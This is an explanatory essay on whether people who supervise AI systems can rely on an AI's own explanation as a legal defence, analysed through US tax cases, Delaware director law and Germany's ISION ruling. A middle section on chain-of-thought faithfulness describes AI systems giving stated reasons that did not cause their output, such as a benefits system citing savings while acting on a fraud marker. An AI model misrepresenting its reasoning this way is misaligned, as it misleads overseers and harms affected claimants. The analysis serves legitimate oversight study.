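# When human overseers may rely on an AI's own explanation as a legal defence

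## What a reliance defence is and what an AI's explanation is

A reliance defence is a legal argument that a court should excuse a person, wholly or partly, because they reasonably followed an expert's advice. Company directors raise it after trusting an auditor, and taxpayers after trusting an accountant. People who supervise AI systems may now want to raise it too, by pointing to the explanation a system gave for its own output.

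Suppose a benefits officer receives a claim for housing support, along with a refusal that an AI system has drafted. According to the draft, the office cannot establish the claimant's income because her bank statements show deposits from an unnamed source, which she has not explained. The officer finds this sensible and signs the refusal. The claimant sues, and her lawyers run her claim through the system again. They discover that the system refuses it only when her record includes a fraud marker, which is on her address because of a previous tenant, and approves it without the marker even though the deposits are the same.

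The officer is an overseer, a person who must approve, review or act on an AI system's output and who answers for the result. The officer's natural reply is "I read the reasons and they made sense." How far that reply helps depends on what the law requires of people who rely on experts, and on what kind of thing those three sentences are.

### Why the law excuses reliance, and where it stops

Few people could run a company or complete a difficult tax return on their own knowledge, so they rely on experts. They usually cannot check the advice without learning the subject or paying a second expert. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyle* (1985), Chief Justice Burger reasoned that most taxpayers cannot spot an error in a lawyer's or accountant's advice on tax law, and that making them get a second opinion would "nullify the very purpose" of asking an expert. In a prosecution of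 the directors of the carpet maker Feltex, the New Zealand judge Jan Doogue called the idea that directors should have done the work themselves "utterly unrealistic", according to the NZ Herald. She went further than Burger and thought that reliance, under the right conditions, makes directors better at their job.

Boyle himself lost, though. As executor of his mother's will, he gave the estate's lawyer all the records and asked several times how the tax return was going, but the lawyer left the filing date off his calendar and filed three months late. The Court upheld the penalty because finding out a deadline takes no special training. On that reasoning, the excuse covers only matters that need expertise, so it would do little for an overseer who failed to notice that a file belonged to a different claimant.

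The conditions exist because the defence is easy to abuse. Strohn (2012) explains the reasoning of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, where he was a judge, in *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung* (roughly, "specialist advice to management as a way out of liability"). If any opinion would do, managers could commission a favourable one and use it to avoid liability. Injured parties would then go uncompensated, and managers would have less reason to be careful.

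### The conditions

A reliance defence has three core conditions. The adviser must be competent in the matter at hand, and the decision-maker must have given the adviser the relevant facts. There must also be no red flag, meaning a fact known to the decision-maker that would make a reasonable person doubt the advice and look further.

US tax law has its own three-part version, which the Tax Court repeated in *Michael S. Oros v. Commissioner* (2012).

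An adviser's competence depends on the question asked. Strohn gives the example of a manager who asks a lawyer specialising in residential tenancies about a hard point of company law. The US Treasury regulation on tax penalties, the Internal Revenue Service's *§ 1.6664–4* (2014), gives a clearer example, in which a taxpayer is not excused after following an investment tip from a friend who is not a tax professional and making no further inquiry.

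Disclosure matters because advice depends on the facts the adviser is given. The National Law Review (2025) points out that a lawyer who had heard the full story might have given a different opinion, or none, and that opposing counsel will ask the lawyer about this. A decision-maker may leave something out in the honest belief that it is irrelevant. Strohn thinks courts will seldom excuse this, and advises managers to discuss with the expert what the expert needs to know.

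Legal systems disagree most about how to treat warning signs that advice is wrong or unreliable. In *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the legal scholar Alexandros Rokas argues that directors in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, lose the defence if they consciously disregard their duties, or learn from their own expertise or an employee's tip that the advice is wrong. On his reading, a director who merely should have known has not acted in bad faith. The tax regulation is stricter, since reliance may be unreasonable if the taxpayer "reasonably should have known" that the adviser lacked the relevant knowledge. In business law symposium slides, Rokas (2025) sorts different jurisdictions' rules on directors into four groups. Delaware requires good faith. California, New York and New Zealand require reasonable reliance,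 with inquiry where circumstances call for it. Australia requires an independent assessment of the advice. Britain, Germany and Greece have no special provision, though in Germany the courts have set the test.

The last two conditions are that the decision-maker actually relied on the advice and did so in good faith. If the benefits officer first read a reason after the lawsuit arrived, the officer could not have relied on it when signing. In Rokas's account of Delaware law, accepting the favourable opinions and rejecting the others does not count as good faith.

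The adviser must also be independent. In *106 LTD., David Palmlund, Tax Matters Partner v. Comm'r* (2011), the U.S. Tax Court refused to accept reliance on an adviser who had helped to structure the transaction in dispute. German law also requires independence. Strohn argues that a lawyer who drafted a contract cannot also review it independently, since he will try to show that his own work was sound. In-house lawyers can qualify, in his view, if management asks them an open question, but hardly if management has already chosen the answer and wants their opinion as legal protection. This condition is a problem for AI explanations because the same system typically drafts the decision and writes the reason for it.

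The defence also raises the threshold question of whether software can be an adviser at all. Rokas concludes that an AI system is not an "expert" under the Delaware statute, so the statute does not apply directly. The tax regulation defines advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person". An overseer who cites a model's explanation is therefore arguing by analogy, at least under these two texts, and neither was written with benefits offices in mind. The analogy is still worth working through because the conditions cover what courts have long wanted to know when someone relies on another's judgment.

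### Who must prove it, and what it achieves

The person claiming the excuse normally has to prove it. In *Boyle*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a taxpayer bears a "heavy burden" to escape a late-filing penalty, and taxpayers must also show grounds for relief from accuracy penalties. German company law presumes that the manager breached a duty and was at fault, so the manager must prove otherwise, including that the expert received every internal fact that might have mattered. Strohn recommends that managers write down, at the time, why they found an opinion plausible. An overseer in the same position would need a record of the system's inputs and outputs, and some evidence of having thought about the output.

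US criminal law places the burden of proof differently. In *When an Executive's Defense May Waive Company Privilege*, Anello and Albert (2026) explain that evidence of a lawyer's advice bears on whether the defendant had unlawful intent. The government must prove that intent, so the defendant only needs to raise reasonable doubt about it.

A successful reliance defence protects the person who relied on the advice but does not correct the decision. Under the tax regulation, the taxpayer avoids the penalty but still owes the tax. Mondaq's *The Feltex decision and its import for other directors* recounts that the Feltex directors did not dispute that the company's accounts broke the financial reporting law. They relied on a provision that gives a complete defence to directors who took "all reasonable and proper steps", and the judge acquitted them. Strohn describes a German manager who kept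 making payments after an auditor had wrongly concluded that the company was not insolvent. The court dismissed the claim against the manager. So a court might one day clear the benefits officer of fault and still set the refusal aside.

### Four levels of access to a model's reasoning

"The AI's explanation" can mean several things, all but one of them texts. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) orders them by their distance from the computation that produces the answer.

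| Level | What it consists of | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Activations, the numbers a network calculates as it processes text, and the causal paths through them | Researchers with the model's files and special tools |
| Raw reasoning trace | The text a model writes while working towards an answer, also called its chain of thought | The developer, and anyone who runs a model whose files are public |
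| Provider's summary | A shortened or filtered version of the trace | Customers who switch it on, where the provider offers it |
| User-facing explanation | The reasons in the answer or report itself | Everyone who reads the answer |

Each step down this table can lose information or distort it. A summary may drop the hedges, false starts and corrections that would have shown a reader how shaky the conclusion was, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be written more for clarity, company policy or persuasion than for accuracy about the process. Li and colleagues argue this, but their experiments cover only the first two levels, and they leave the gaps further down to future work.

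Most overseers are at the bottom of the table because providers limit access to the model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the current models omit even that by default. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas and that the arrangement prevents misuse. Each response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer can send back in later turns but cannot read. Several current models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

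OpenAI likewise does not return the reasoning text of its models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. It offers an optional summary, but a thread on its developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reports a fault that made one version of the summary come back empty on three models. Some earlier models gave more access. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, which the Claude 4 models replaced with a summary.

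All of this describes what software developers can obtain. The benefits officer uses an application that someone else built and sees only what the builder chose to display, usually just the user-facing explanation. An agency that runs an open-weight model (one whose files the developer has published) on its own machines could keep the raw traces and could, in principle, have specialists examine the activations.

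### Faithful explanations and justifications

A faithful explanation correctly states the factors that caused the model's output. Li and colleagues apply a demanding version of this standard to single reasoning steps. A step is faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. Faithfulness therefore depends on how the text relates to the model's computation, so an overseer cannot establish it by reading the text alone. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) also treats faithfulness this way, and looks for unfaithful reasoning by comparing the visible steps with the computation across the network's layers.

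The raw trace is not guaranteed to be a faithful account either. Experiments with planted cues have shown that it can leave out what swayed the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes stated steps one at a time and classes some models' reasoning as decoration.

A justification, by contrast, gives reasons that support an answer and that a reader can check independently, whether or not those reasons caused the answer. Suppose a claimant has savings of twice the legal limit, and the benefits system refuses her because of the old fraud marker but gives her savings as the reason. The refusal is correct and the justification is good, since anyone can compare her bank statement with the limit. But the explanation is unfaithful, and the system may also refuse the next claimant at that address, who has no savings.

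Now suppose the system counts one savings account twice, gets a total above the limit, and refuses for that reason. Its explanation shows the sum exactly as the system calculated it, so the explanation is faithful even though the refusal is wrong. One practical advantage of a faithful explanation is that an officer who adds up the figures will find the error that caused the refusal.

An explanation can also read well and fail as a justification. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a model reported a security hole in a piece of code, based on a coherent but mistaken argument. It argued that null characters, which mark the end of a text in C, could appear inside the input and make the program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The reserved space is enough, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. Three AI judges unanimously accepted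 the analysis even though they had the code and a reference answer, while two human reviews rejected it. The error could be spotted without knowing whether the explanation was faithful, which nobody established.

A human lawyer, too, may reach a conclusion by instinct, or to please a client, and write the supporting argument afterwards. Strohn would have a manager check a written opinion for internal contradictions, missing case law, superficial treatment and unexplained one-sidedness, all of which are defects of justification. The law deals with hidden motives mainly through the independence condition, which concerns what else might have driven the advice. A human adviser's motives usually leave outward signs, such as a fee or involvement in the original deal. The three sentences gave the benefits officer no comparable sign of the fraud marker, and the officer would have had to know to look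 for it in the file.

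## Neonatology Associates: the three-part test in US tax law

The US Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), set out its standard test for reliance on an expert in July 2000. It ruled against doctors in New Jersey who had bought life insurance and believed what the salesman told them about tax. *Reasonable Cause and Good Faith* (2021), an IRS training document for tax examiners, still describes the test as the one that courts generally apply.

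### What the doctors bought

After Congress rewrote the tax code in 1986, two insurance salesmen in California, Stephen Ross and Donald Murphy, saw a chance to sell a new tax-avoidance scheme to the owners of small companies. They used voluntary employees' beneficiary associations, which are tax-exempt bodies that provide members with benefits such as life insurance. A company would pay premiums into its own plan and deduct them as a business expense. Barry Cohen, another longtime insurance salesman, sold the plans to medical professionals. His customers included Ophelia Mall, who owned Neonatology Associates, and the doctors who owned Lakewood Radiology.

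The premiums were far higher than the cost of the insurance. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, Neonatology paid $9,906 in a year for one policy on Mall's life. The insurance itself cost $1,689.85, and the rest, about $8,216, went into an account that earned interest. The sales material promised a tax deduction "going in and a permanent tax deferral coming out". A doctor could later convert the policy into an individual one and borrow against the accumulated money. The interest on the loan matched the interest credited to the account, so borrowing cost nothing, and the death benefit, which is normally free of income tax, would eventually repay the loan. The owners would get money out of their companies without ever paying tax on it.

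The IRS disallowed $43,615 of Neonatology's deductions and $986,826 of Lakewood's, and taxed the owners on the excess premiums. It also added a 20% penalty for negligence. According to a table reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Rules No Deductions for VEBA Contributions by Medical Corporations* (2000), the IRS sought $82,933 in extra tax for 1991 alone from Arthur Hirshkowitz, one of Lakewood's owners, and his wife, plus a penalty of $16,587. Judge David Laro agreed with the IRS that the excess premiums were disguised payments of company profits to the owners. He still had to decide whether the doctors' reliance on others excused them from the penalties.

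### The test, and why the doctors failed it

The doctors argued that various professionals had approached them about the plans. They had relied, they claimed, on opinion letters by tax lawyers and accountants and on discussions with insurance brokers. Certified accountants had also prepared their tax returns. Laro replied that a taxpayer who wants to escape the penalty must prove three things, each to the standard of "more likely than not":

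1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

Laro found that none of the doctors had met any of these requirements. They had really taken their advice from Cohen, who was neither a lawyer nor an accountant and, as far as Laro could tell, had never posed as a tax professional. Most of them also knew he was closely involved in the scheme and would profit from the sale.

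The opinion letters did not help because no doctor testified credibly to having seen one, and the evidence contained no letter by a competent, independent tax professional. Even if good letters existed, they could not have influenced doctors who had not read them.

Laro was also unimpressed by the accountants' work on the returns. An accountant who prepares a return has not necessarily formed an opinion on every item in it, and with one possible exception the doctors had never asked for an opinion on the insurance premiums. AI systems that complete forms raise the same problem. If a system copies a figure from one document to another, its output contains no analysis of whether the figure belongs there. An overseer who never asked for that analysis has no advice about the figure to rely on.

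The possible exception was Hirshkowitz, who had shown his accountant something about the plan. The accountant had expressed reservations, though none that Hirshkowitz considered "major". On appeal, the Third Circuit acknowledged in *Neonatology Associates, P.A. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2002) that he had done more than his colleagues, who had avoided looking into the plan. He still lost, because he had not shown which documents the accountant saw, what the accountant advised, or how well qualified the accountant was. Someone who consults a chatbot can easily prove the first two points by saving the conversation, but the third is harder because a transcript is not evidence that the system was competent to answer.

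The doctors' knowledge counted against them too. Mall knew that she could buy ordinary life insurance for much less through two medical associations, but chose Cohen's plan for its tax benefits. Laro thought that any prudent person, and especially an educated physician, would have asked a tax professional about benefits that were "simply too good to be true". The appeals judges agreed. Both courts expected the doctors to notice that the offer was suspicious and ask someone who knew tax law, but not to work out the law themselves.

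The doctors did win one argument about reliance. The IRS had asked the court to impose a further penalty of up to $25,000 on each taxpayer for making frivolous arguments. Laro refused, partly because the doctors had reasonably relied on their trial lawyers' advice that the arguments had merit. Trial lawyers are qualified to judge whether an argument is worth making in court, but Cohen was not qualified to advise on the tax treatment of a premium.

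### Advisers with a stake in the deal

Cohen would have failed the test even with a degree in tax law. According to Laro, a taxpayer can reasonably rely on a professional's independent advice. Reliance may be unreasonable if the adviser is a promoter or insider, or has a built-in conflict of interest that the taxpayer knew or should have known about. Relying on the promoter's sales documents may also be unreasonable.

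A promoter earns money only if the customer buys, so he would recommend the plan whether or not it complied with the law. His recommendation is therefore no evidence that it complies. Ross and Murphy's company had also paid the Medical Society of New Jersey about $25,000 to endorse one of the plans. The appeals judges gave this endorsement no weight because the society had received money for it and had no obvious expertise in tax.

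The Third Circuit suggested in a footnote that the test should perhaps be stricter, allowing professional advice as a defence only if the professional's fee does not depend on the opinion, but it left the point for a future case. For now, the rule depends partly on what the taxpayer could have known, so a conflict of interest that no reasonable customer would have discovered does not automatically defeat the defence.

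For an AI system, the nearest equivalent of a promoter's sales documents is the vendor's own description of the product's accuracy. An overseer who chose a system on that basis alone would have a weak defence under this rule. Tests by someone with no interest in the sale would be better evidence that the system was competent.

### *Boyle* and the Treasury regulation

Laro built on *United States v. Boyle*, the 1985 Supreme Court case about Boyle, an executor whose lawyer missed a filing date. Appeals courts had disagreed about such cases. One excused taxpayers who were unfamiliar with tax law, told their lawyers everything and stayed in touch with them, and Boyle had won in the lower courts on that basis. Others held that taxpayers cannot hand over the duty to file on time.

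The U.S. Supreme Court wanted a clear rule and based it on what the taxpayer had left to the expert. If a lawyer wrongly advises that no return is necessary, the client has relied on advice about the law and may have a good excuse, but a client whose lawyer forgets to file has no such excuse. The Court declined to decide the intermediate case, where the adviser gives the client the wrong filing deadline and the client files by that date.

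Chief Justice Burger also distinguished Boyle's relationship with his lawyer from his duty to the government. Boyle may have been reasonable to trust the lawyer to file on time, and that might resolve a dispute between them, but Boyle still had the duty to file. Likewise, an overseer could have a good claim against the company that supplied a faulty AI system but no defence against the person the decision harmed.

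How much *Boyle* rules out is still in dispute. The Tax Adviser (2015) reported that the IRS, the Justice Department and some courts take a hard line when taxpayers blame an adviser for late filing or payment. It cited the Third Circuit's decision in *Estate of Thouron* (2014) to show that *Boyle* does not prevent relief in every such case. Electronic filing has since complicated the matter. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office within the IRS, explains that preparers who expect to file more than ten individual returns a year must now file them electronically. In *Lee v. United States* (2023), another appeals court applied *Boyle* to a taxpayer whose accountant had failed to do so.

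The penalties in *Neonatology* were for inaccurate returns, and a Treasury regulation governs when such penalties are excused. Under the IRS (2014) text, the decision depends on all the circumstances, usually most of all on how much effort the taxpayer made to get the tax right. The taxpayer's education and business experience also matter, which explains why Laro repeatedly noted that the taxpayers were physicians.

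The regulation also sets minimum requirements for advice, but meeting them all does not guarantee that the taxpayer's defence will succeed. The advice must take account of all the relevant facts, including the taxpayer's reasons for entering the transaction. A taxpayer who withholds a fact fails this requirement if he knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was relevant.

The advice also must not rest on unreasonable assumptions, such as one the taxpayer has reason to know is probably false. Whether the adviser explains the advice matters here. If an opinion says it assumes that the client invested to earn a profit, the client can read this and will know whether it is true. Likewise, the benefits officer could have checked the stated claim about the deposits but not the unstated reliance on the fraud marker.

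### A taxpayer who succeeded

In February 2026 the Tax Court excused the taxpayers in *George v. Commissioner* from the penalties the IRS sought for negligence and for substantially understating their tax. The Georges had claimed tax credits for research at the family's agricultural business, relying on alliantgroup, a firm that specialises in such credits. Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning at length.

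On competence, the court noted that alliantgroup had more than 12 years' experience of these studies. A lawyer who specialised in research credits for agriculture worked on the project. Frost PLLC, an accounting firm that had worked with the business for years, had recommended alliantgroup, so the family was not relying only on alliantgroup's own word for its expertise.

For the information part of the test, the business gave alliantgroup open access to its books and to the data it routinely collected during production. The advisers could interview anyone from senior executives to field technicians, and Frost supplied further documents and verified facts. The court saw no reason to doubt the data, because the business already used them for purposes such as working out how much to pay its growers and had not prepared them specially to support a tax claim.

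The court assessed good faith by looking at the advice itself. The study had taken three years, and the reports described the research activities and the calculations in depth. The court therefore found it reasonable to conclude that the family had relied on the advice in good faith. The IRS objected that nobody from Frost had testified and asked the court to presume that the testimony would have hurt the family. The court replied that the evidence would favour the family even with that presumption.

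The blog's author, Jack Townsend, describes alliantgroup as legitimate but controversial, and thinks that Frost's involvement influenced the court. This seems right. Like Cohen, alliantgroup had something to sell, but the Georges also had their own accountants, who knew the business and checked the facts. The doctors had nobody comparable, apart from Hirshkowitz's accountant, whose advice is unknown.

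Applying the court's reasoning about thoroughness to AI would be risky. A long, detailed report from a human firm is some evidence of care because it takes people a lot of work to produce. A language model can write an equally detailed report in minutes, whether or not anyone has checked its facts. An overseer citing *George* would do better to point to the full access to records and the outside accountants than to the length of the model's explanation.

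### Tax software

Taxpayers blamed computers for errors in their returns long before chatbots existed, and the courts have seldom been sympathetic. They usually quote *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), in which the Tax Court called tax software "only as good as the information one inputs".

TaxProf Blog (2010) describes a typical case. A taxpayer named Lam confused capital gains and losses with ordinary income and expenses while using the popular tax program TurboTax. Citing Wikipedia, she compared herself with Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes on his taxes with TurboTax. The U.S. Tax Court accepted that her errors were honest but found that she had not acted as a prudent person would. She had not consulted a tax professional or looked up the form's instructions on the IRS website, and no flaw in the program explained the mistakes. In *Bulakites* (2017),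 which The Tax Adviser reports, another taxpayer blamed TurboTax, and the court quoted *Bunney* and upheld the penalties.

Users of tax software sometimes win. In *Lam*, the court acknowledged that it had found a software user's behaviour reasonable in *Thompson* (2007), based on all the evidence in that case. In *Olsen v. Comm'r*, the U.S. Tax Court excused a taxpayer who had left interest income out of a 2007 return made with tax software, because an isolated transcription error is compatible with good faith. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, calls the ruling a "wrongful approval of the TurboTax defense" and points out that it has no value as precedent. The label is a little misleading, since Olsen's excuse was that he had made a mistake entering the data, not that he had trusted the program.

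These cases are a weaker guide to language models than to conventional tax programs. In a conventional program, the user decides what kind of income a payment is, and the program applies fixed rules to that choice. If the result is wrong, the user's entry is the likely cause. A chatbot user can describe the payment accurately and still get a wrong answer, because the model classifies the payment itself. It acts more like an adviser, and the *Bunney* sentence does not cover its mistakes.

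*Dealers Auto Auction* (2025) is more relevant. The Tax Court refused to rule out a software malfunction as an excuse, but it found no proof that one had occurred and no adequate controls. This emphasis on controls matches the penalty regulation, which generally excuses a company that relied on wrong data from its own divisions if it had reasonable procedures for finding such errors. An overseer of an AI system would likewise need a way to catch mistakes before they caused harm, such as regularly comparing a sample of outputs with the original files.

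Proving that a language model malfunctioned may be difficult. A conventional program that adds two numbers incorrectly has plainly malfunctioned, and a technician can usually reproduce the error. A language model may give a different answer when someone repeats the question, and it can give a wrong answer without any part of the software failing. A user who had been warned about such errors could hardly present one as an unforeseeable breakdown.

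### AI tax advice

Official guidance does warn taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?*, published in June 2024 and last updated in January 2026, recommends checking calculations and consulting qualified professionals where necessary, and reminds taxpayers that they are ultimately responsible for their returns. It cites an informal Washington Post review in which chatbots from two leading tax preparation companies gave inaccurate or irrelevant answers up to half the time when first asked 16 complex tax questions. However, AI has improved so much since June 2024 that the review is a poor guide to current systems.

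Some commentators have read more into the guidance than it contains. In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, Wood (2026) writes that, according to the Taxpayer Advocate, relying on AI advice that no tax professional has vetted is unlikely to count as reasonable, which would mean no relief from penalties. The guidance he links to does not discuss penalties or reasonable cause. Wood's prediction may still be correct, because a court could treat a prominent official warning as one reason why a taxpayer should have known better, but that would be the court's own conclusion.

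As of December 2026, the Tax Court does not appear to have ruled on a taxpayer's claim that a chatbot's bad advice should excuse a penalty. It has dealt with AI in other cases, such as *Clinco* (2026), which concerned invented legal citations and is the subject of the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*.

A taxpayer who relied on a chatbot's explanation would have trouble with the rules on advice, because the regulation covers only a person's analysis or conclusion. This is less of a problem if an accountant consulted the chatbot, considered its answer and then gave advice, since the taxpayer can point to the accountant's conclusion. Someone who used the chatbot without an accountant might do better under the regulation's general rule, which allows reliance on professional advice "or other facts" if the reliance was reasonable and in good faith.

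One IRS example shows how this can work without an expert. A worker doing odd jobs for a company receives a wage statement for $29,729 and copies the figure onto his tax return. The statement leaves out $1,467 that he earned. He has an excuse because his hours and pay varied from week to week and he had no reason to notice the gap. He would generally lose the excuse if the figure conflicted with what he knew about his pay.

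A chatbot that added up a taxpayer's receipts incorrectly would fit this example fairly well. One that was wrong about whether the expenses were deductible would fit less well, because the wage statement reports a fact and does not interpret the law. In either case the taxpayer's own effort would matter most, and a court would probably ask whether the taxpayer had at least checked the answer against the IRS's published instructions, which Lam had not consulted.

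## Company directors: the Delaware statute and Germany's ISION ruling

Company directors resemble AI overseers more closely than taxpayers do. Their decisions affect other people's money, and they usually work from reports they didn't write. Delaware protects them with a short statute, section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law. Germany has no such statute, so its Federal Court of Justice developed a test, best known from a 2011 case about the internet company ISION.

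### Section 141(e), element by element

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's own records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements from its officers, employees or board committees. They can also rely on "any other person", such as an outside lawyer, banker or accountant, but only if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's "professional or expert competence" and the company selected the person with reasonable care. FindLaw (2026) reproduces section 172 of the same law, which applies the same rule to directors who rely on other people's figures when deciding whether the company can afford a dividend.

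In his CLS Blue Sky Blog article, Rokas calls good faith the most important and the trickiest of these requirements. A director who knows the advice is wrong is not acting in good faith, but Rokas says Delaware does not expect directors to assess the substance of the advice themselves.

To meet the competence requirement, a director only has to reasonably believe that the adviser is competent. If a board hires a respected valuation firm whose analyst invented his qualifications, the directors can still have a defence, because they had good grounds to think the firm was competent. A board that trusted an AI system would need similar grounds, such as results from tests on comparable valuations.

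Management can select the expert on the company's behalf, so directors need not interview every consultant. The law professor Langenbucher writes in *Ownership and Trust* (2025) that courts strictly review both the selection and the directors' belief in the expert's competence. They do not apply the business judgment rule to either. Under that rule, courts generally leave commercial decisions alone if the directors acted loyally and carefully.

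Directors are not always "fully protected" under section 141(e). According to *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law*, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, has limited the protection to directors who have no personal interest in the deal and face a claim of carelessness. The article argues that directors with a personal interest should also be protected if the unfair part of the deal came from the expert's advice. The law firm Skadden (2014) warned that the same court's reading of the statute in *Rural Metro* gave too little protection to careful directors, who might expect section 141(e) to protect their reputations as well as their money.

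### *Smith v. Van Gorkom*: a price with no valuation behind it

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent even though they had listened to two senior officers before voting. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, negotiated its sale to the financier Jay Pritzker at $55 a share, when the shares were trading at about $38. In September 1980 he called a board meeting without telling most of the directors what it was about, spoke for about 20 minutes and gave them no written summary. The board agreed to the sale after about two hours.

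The directors argued that they had relied on Van Gorkom's presentation and on the chief financial officer, Donald Romans, who told them that $55 was at the beginning of the fair range. The court ruled that neither statement was a report of the kind section 141(e) protects, and explained that the statute protects "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom had suggested the $55 to Pritzker himself and knew little about the terms of the merger agreement. Romans had calculated whether a buyer could finance a purchase at various prices, not what the company was worth. Nobody asked Van Gorkom how he had arrived at the figure, or asked Romans why he put it at the bottom of his range.

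The directors did not have to value Trans Union themselves, but by asking a question or two about the price they would have learned that nobody else had valued it either. An AI-written briefing could also hide the lack of a valuation. A system summarising a study like Romans's might turn "a buyer could borrow enough to pay $55" into "$55 is a fair price", which would look just like a conclusion based on a proper valuation.

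Asking the system where the figure came from is sensible, but less conclusive than asking Romans, who knew what he had calculated. The model's answer may not reflect how it produced the figure. The directors would do better to ask for the valuation itself and have someone rework the figures.

The ruling alarmed Delaware's directors, and in 1986 the state's legislature allowed companies to adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Such clauses are now common. Where a company has one, shareholders seeking damages from directors personally have to show something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith. Directors with this protection have less need of section 141(e), but an overseer in a benefits office has no such clause.

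### *Brehm v. Eisner*: how to defeat the defence

The same court treated the directors of the Walt Disney Company more leniently. Disney hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him after 14 months, with a severance package that shareholders valued at about $140 million. The board had taken advice on his contract from Graef Crystal, an expert on executive pay. Crystal later said he wished he had made a spreadsheet showing what it would cost to fire Ovitz. The shareholders argued that the board could not rely on an expert who had never calculated that cost.

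In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their complaint, though it let them try again with a better one. (They did, and lost after a long trial.) The judges would not infer from the missing spreadsheet that the board had ignored the cost. They gave examples of what shareholders could allege, with specific facts, to overcome a board's reliance on an expert:

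1. The directors did not actually rely on the expert.
2. They did not rely in good faith.
3. They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's professional competence.
4. The company did not select the expert with reasonable care, and the directors were responsible for that.
5. The directors failed to consider something important and available that was so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert advised.
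6. The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The rule about obvious omissions is useful for thinking about AI because it applies however good the expert is. If an AI-written report on an acquisition left out the target company's debts, directors who failed to notice would probably lose the defence. They would probably keep it if the report included the debts but applied a slightly wrong interest rate.

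Delaware shareholders must allege these facts at the start of the lawsuit, before they can question the directors under oath. German managers, like American taxpayers, have to prove their own defence. A Delaware board and a German board could therefore skim the same flawed AI report equally carelessly, and only the German board might be held liable, because the Delaware shareholders never found out how their directors had used the report. System logs might help the shareholders by showing whether a director opened the document before the vote.

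### The ISION case

According to Gärtner's (2012) survey of German rulings on directors' liability, *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010/2011*, ISION planned to finance the purchase of another business with its own shares, which it would borrow from its majority shareholder. It would then issue new shares to that shareholder, who would pay for them by giving up the right to get the borrowed ones back.

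The Federal Court of Justice held that a company cannot accept its own shares as payment for new ones. The shareholder therefore owed cash for the new shares the company had already issued, and it never paid. After ISION went insolvent, its administrator sued two former members of the management board, which runs a German company, and a member of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers.

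The managers replied that they had followed legal advice. It had come from their co-defendant, a supervisory board member and lawyer whose firm regularly advised ISION. Langenbucher adds that the lawyer had suggested the plan himself and that his firm was working on it. The managers had asked him no questions. The court held them liable. It also held the lawyer liable because, with his specialist knowledge, he should have seen the legal problem. The managers could not excuse themselves by pointing to his role as their overseer, since his duty to monitor them existed alongside their own duties.

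Germany also has a business judgment rule, but it does not cover decisions about whether to obey the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2021) explains that some scholars wanted a "legal judgement rule", which would have let directors choose a favourable reading of unsettled law without risking liability if a court later disagreed. The Federal Court of Justice rejected that rule in ISION. Directors who get the law wrong can escape liability only if the mistake was not their fault.

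To show that, directors who lack the necessary expertise must have consulted an independent professional qualified to answer the question, fully described the company's circumstances, disclosed the necessary documents, and carefully checked the advice for plausibility.

Directors who do all this are in a strong position. In *Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung*, Strohn explains that the court does not attribute the adviser's mistakes to the manager. Managers must still notice that there is a legal question. Strohn thinks one can normally expect this of them, and that those who lack even this awareness may be liable for having accepted the job.

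Strohn accepts that the ISION managers could assume their lawyer had checked his own plan, since lawyers have a professional duty to propose the legally safest route. But the court held that the managers had their own duty to review the proposal, which they could pass to an expert only if that expert carried out a separate review and had not designed the plan. If an independent reviewer then objects, the managers must drop the plan or have someone examine it again. They may not go back to the original lawyer's more convenient opinion.

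An AI system that designs a transaction and then explains why it is lawful is in a similar position to the ISION lawyer. Its explanation is not a separate review, even though the system has no fee or reputation to protect. If it misread the law when designing the plan, it may well repeat the error in its explanation, and it is not clear that asking the same model in a new conversation would help. Another developer's model would be a better reviewer, although two models trained on much the same legal texts could make the same mistake.

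Taylor Wessing reads ISION's independence requirement as allowing a company's own legal department to do the review if it has the expertise. Mondaq's *Increased Liability for Board Members* reports that a regional court in Munich also considers in-house legal departments generally suitable.

### What the plausibility check requires

Strohn calls the plausibility check the most problematic requirement and finds it easier to say what fails it than what passes. At a minimum, managers must read the opinion thoroughly and consider whether they, as laypeople, understand it and find it convincing. If it runs to several hundred pages, they must ask for a summary, since too much information can be as useless as too little.

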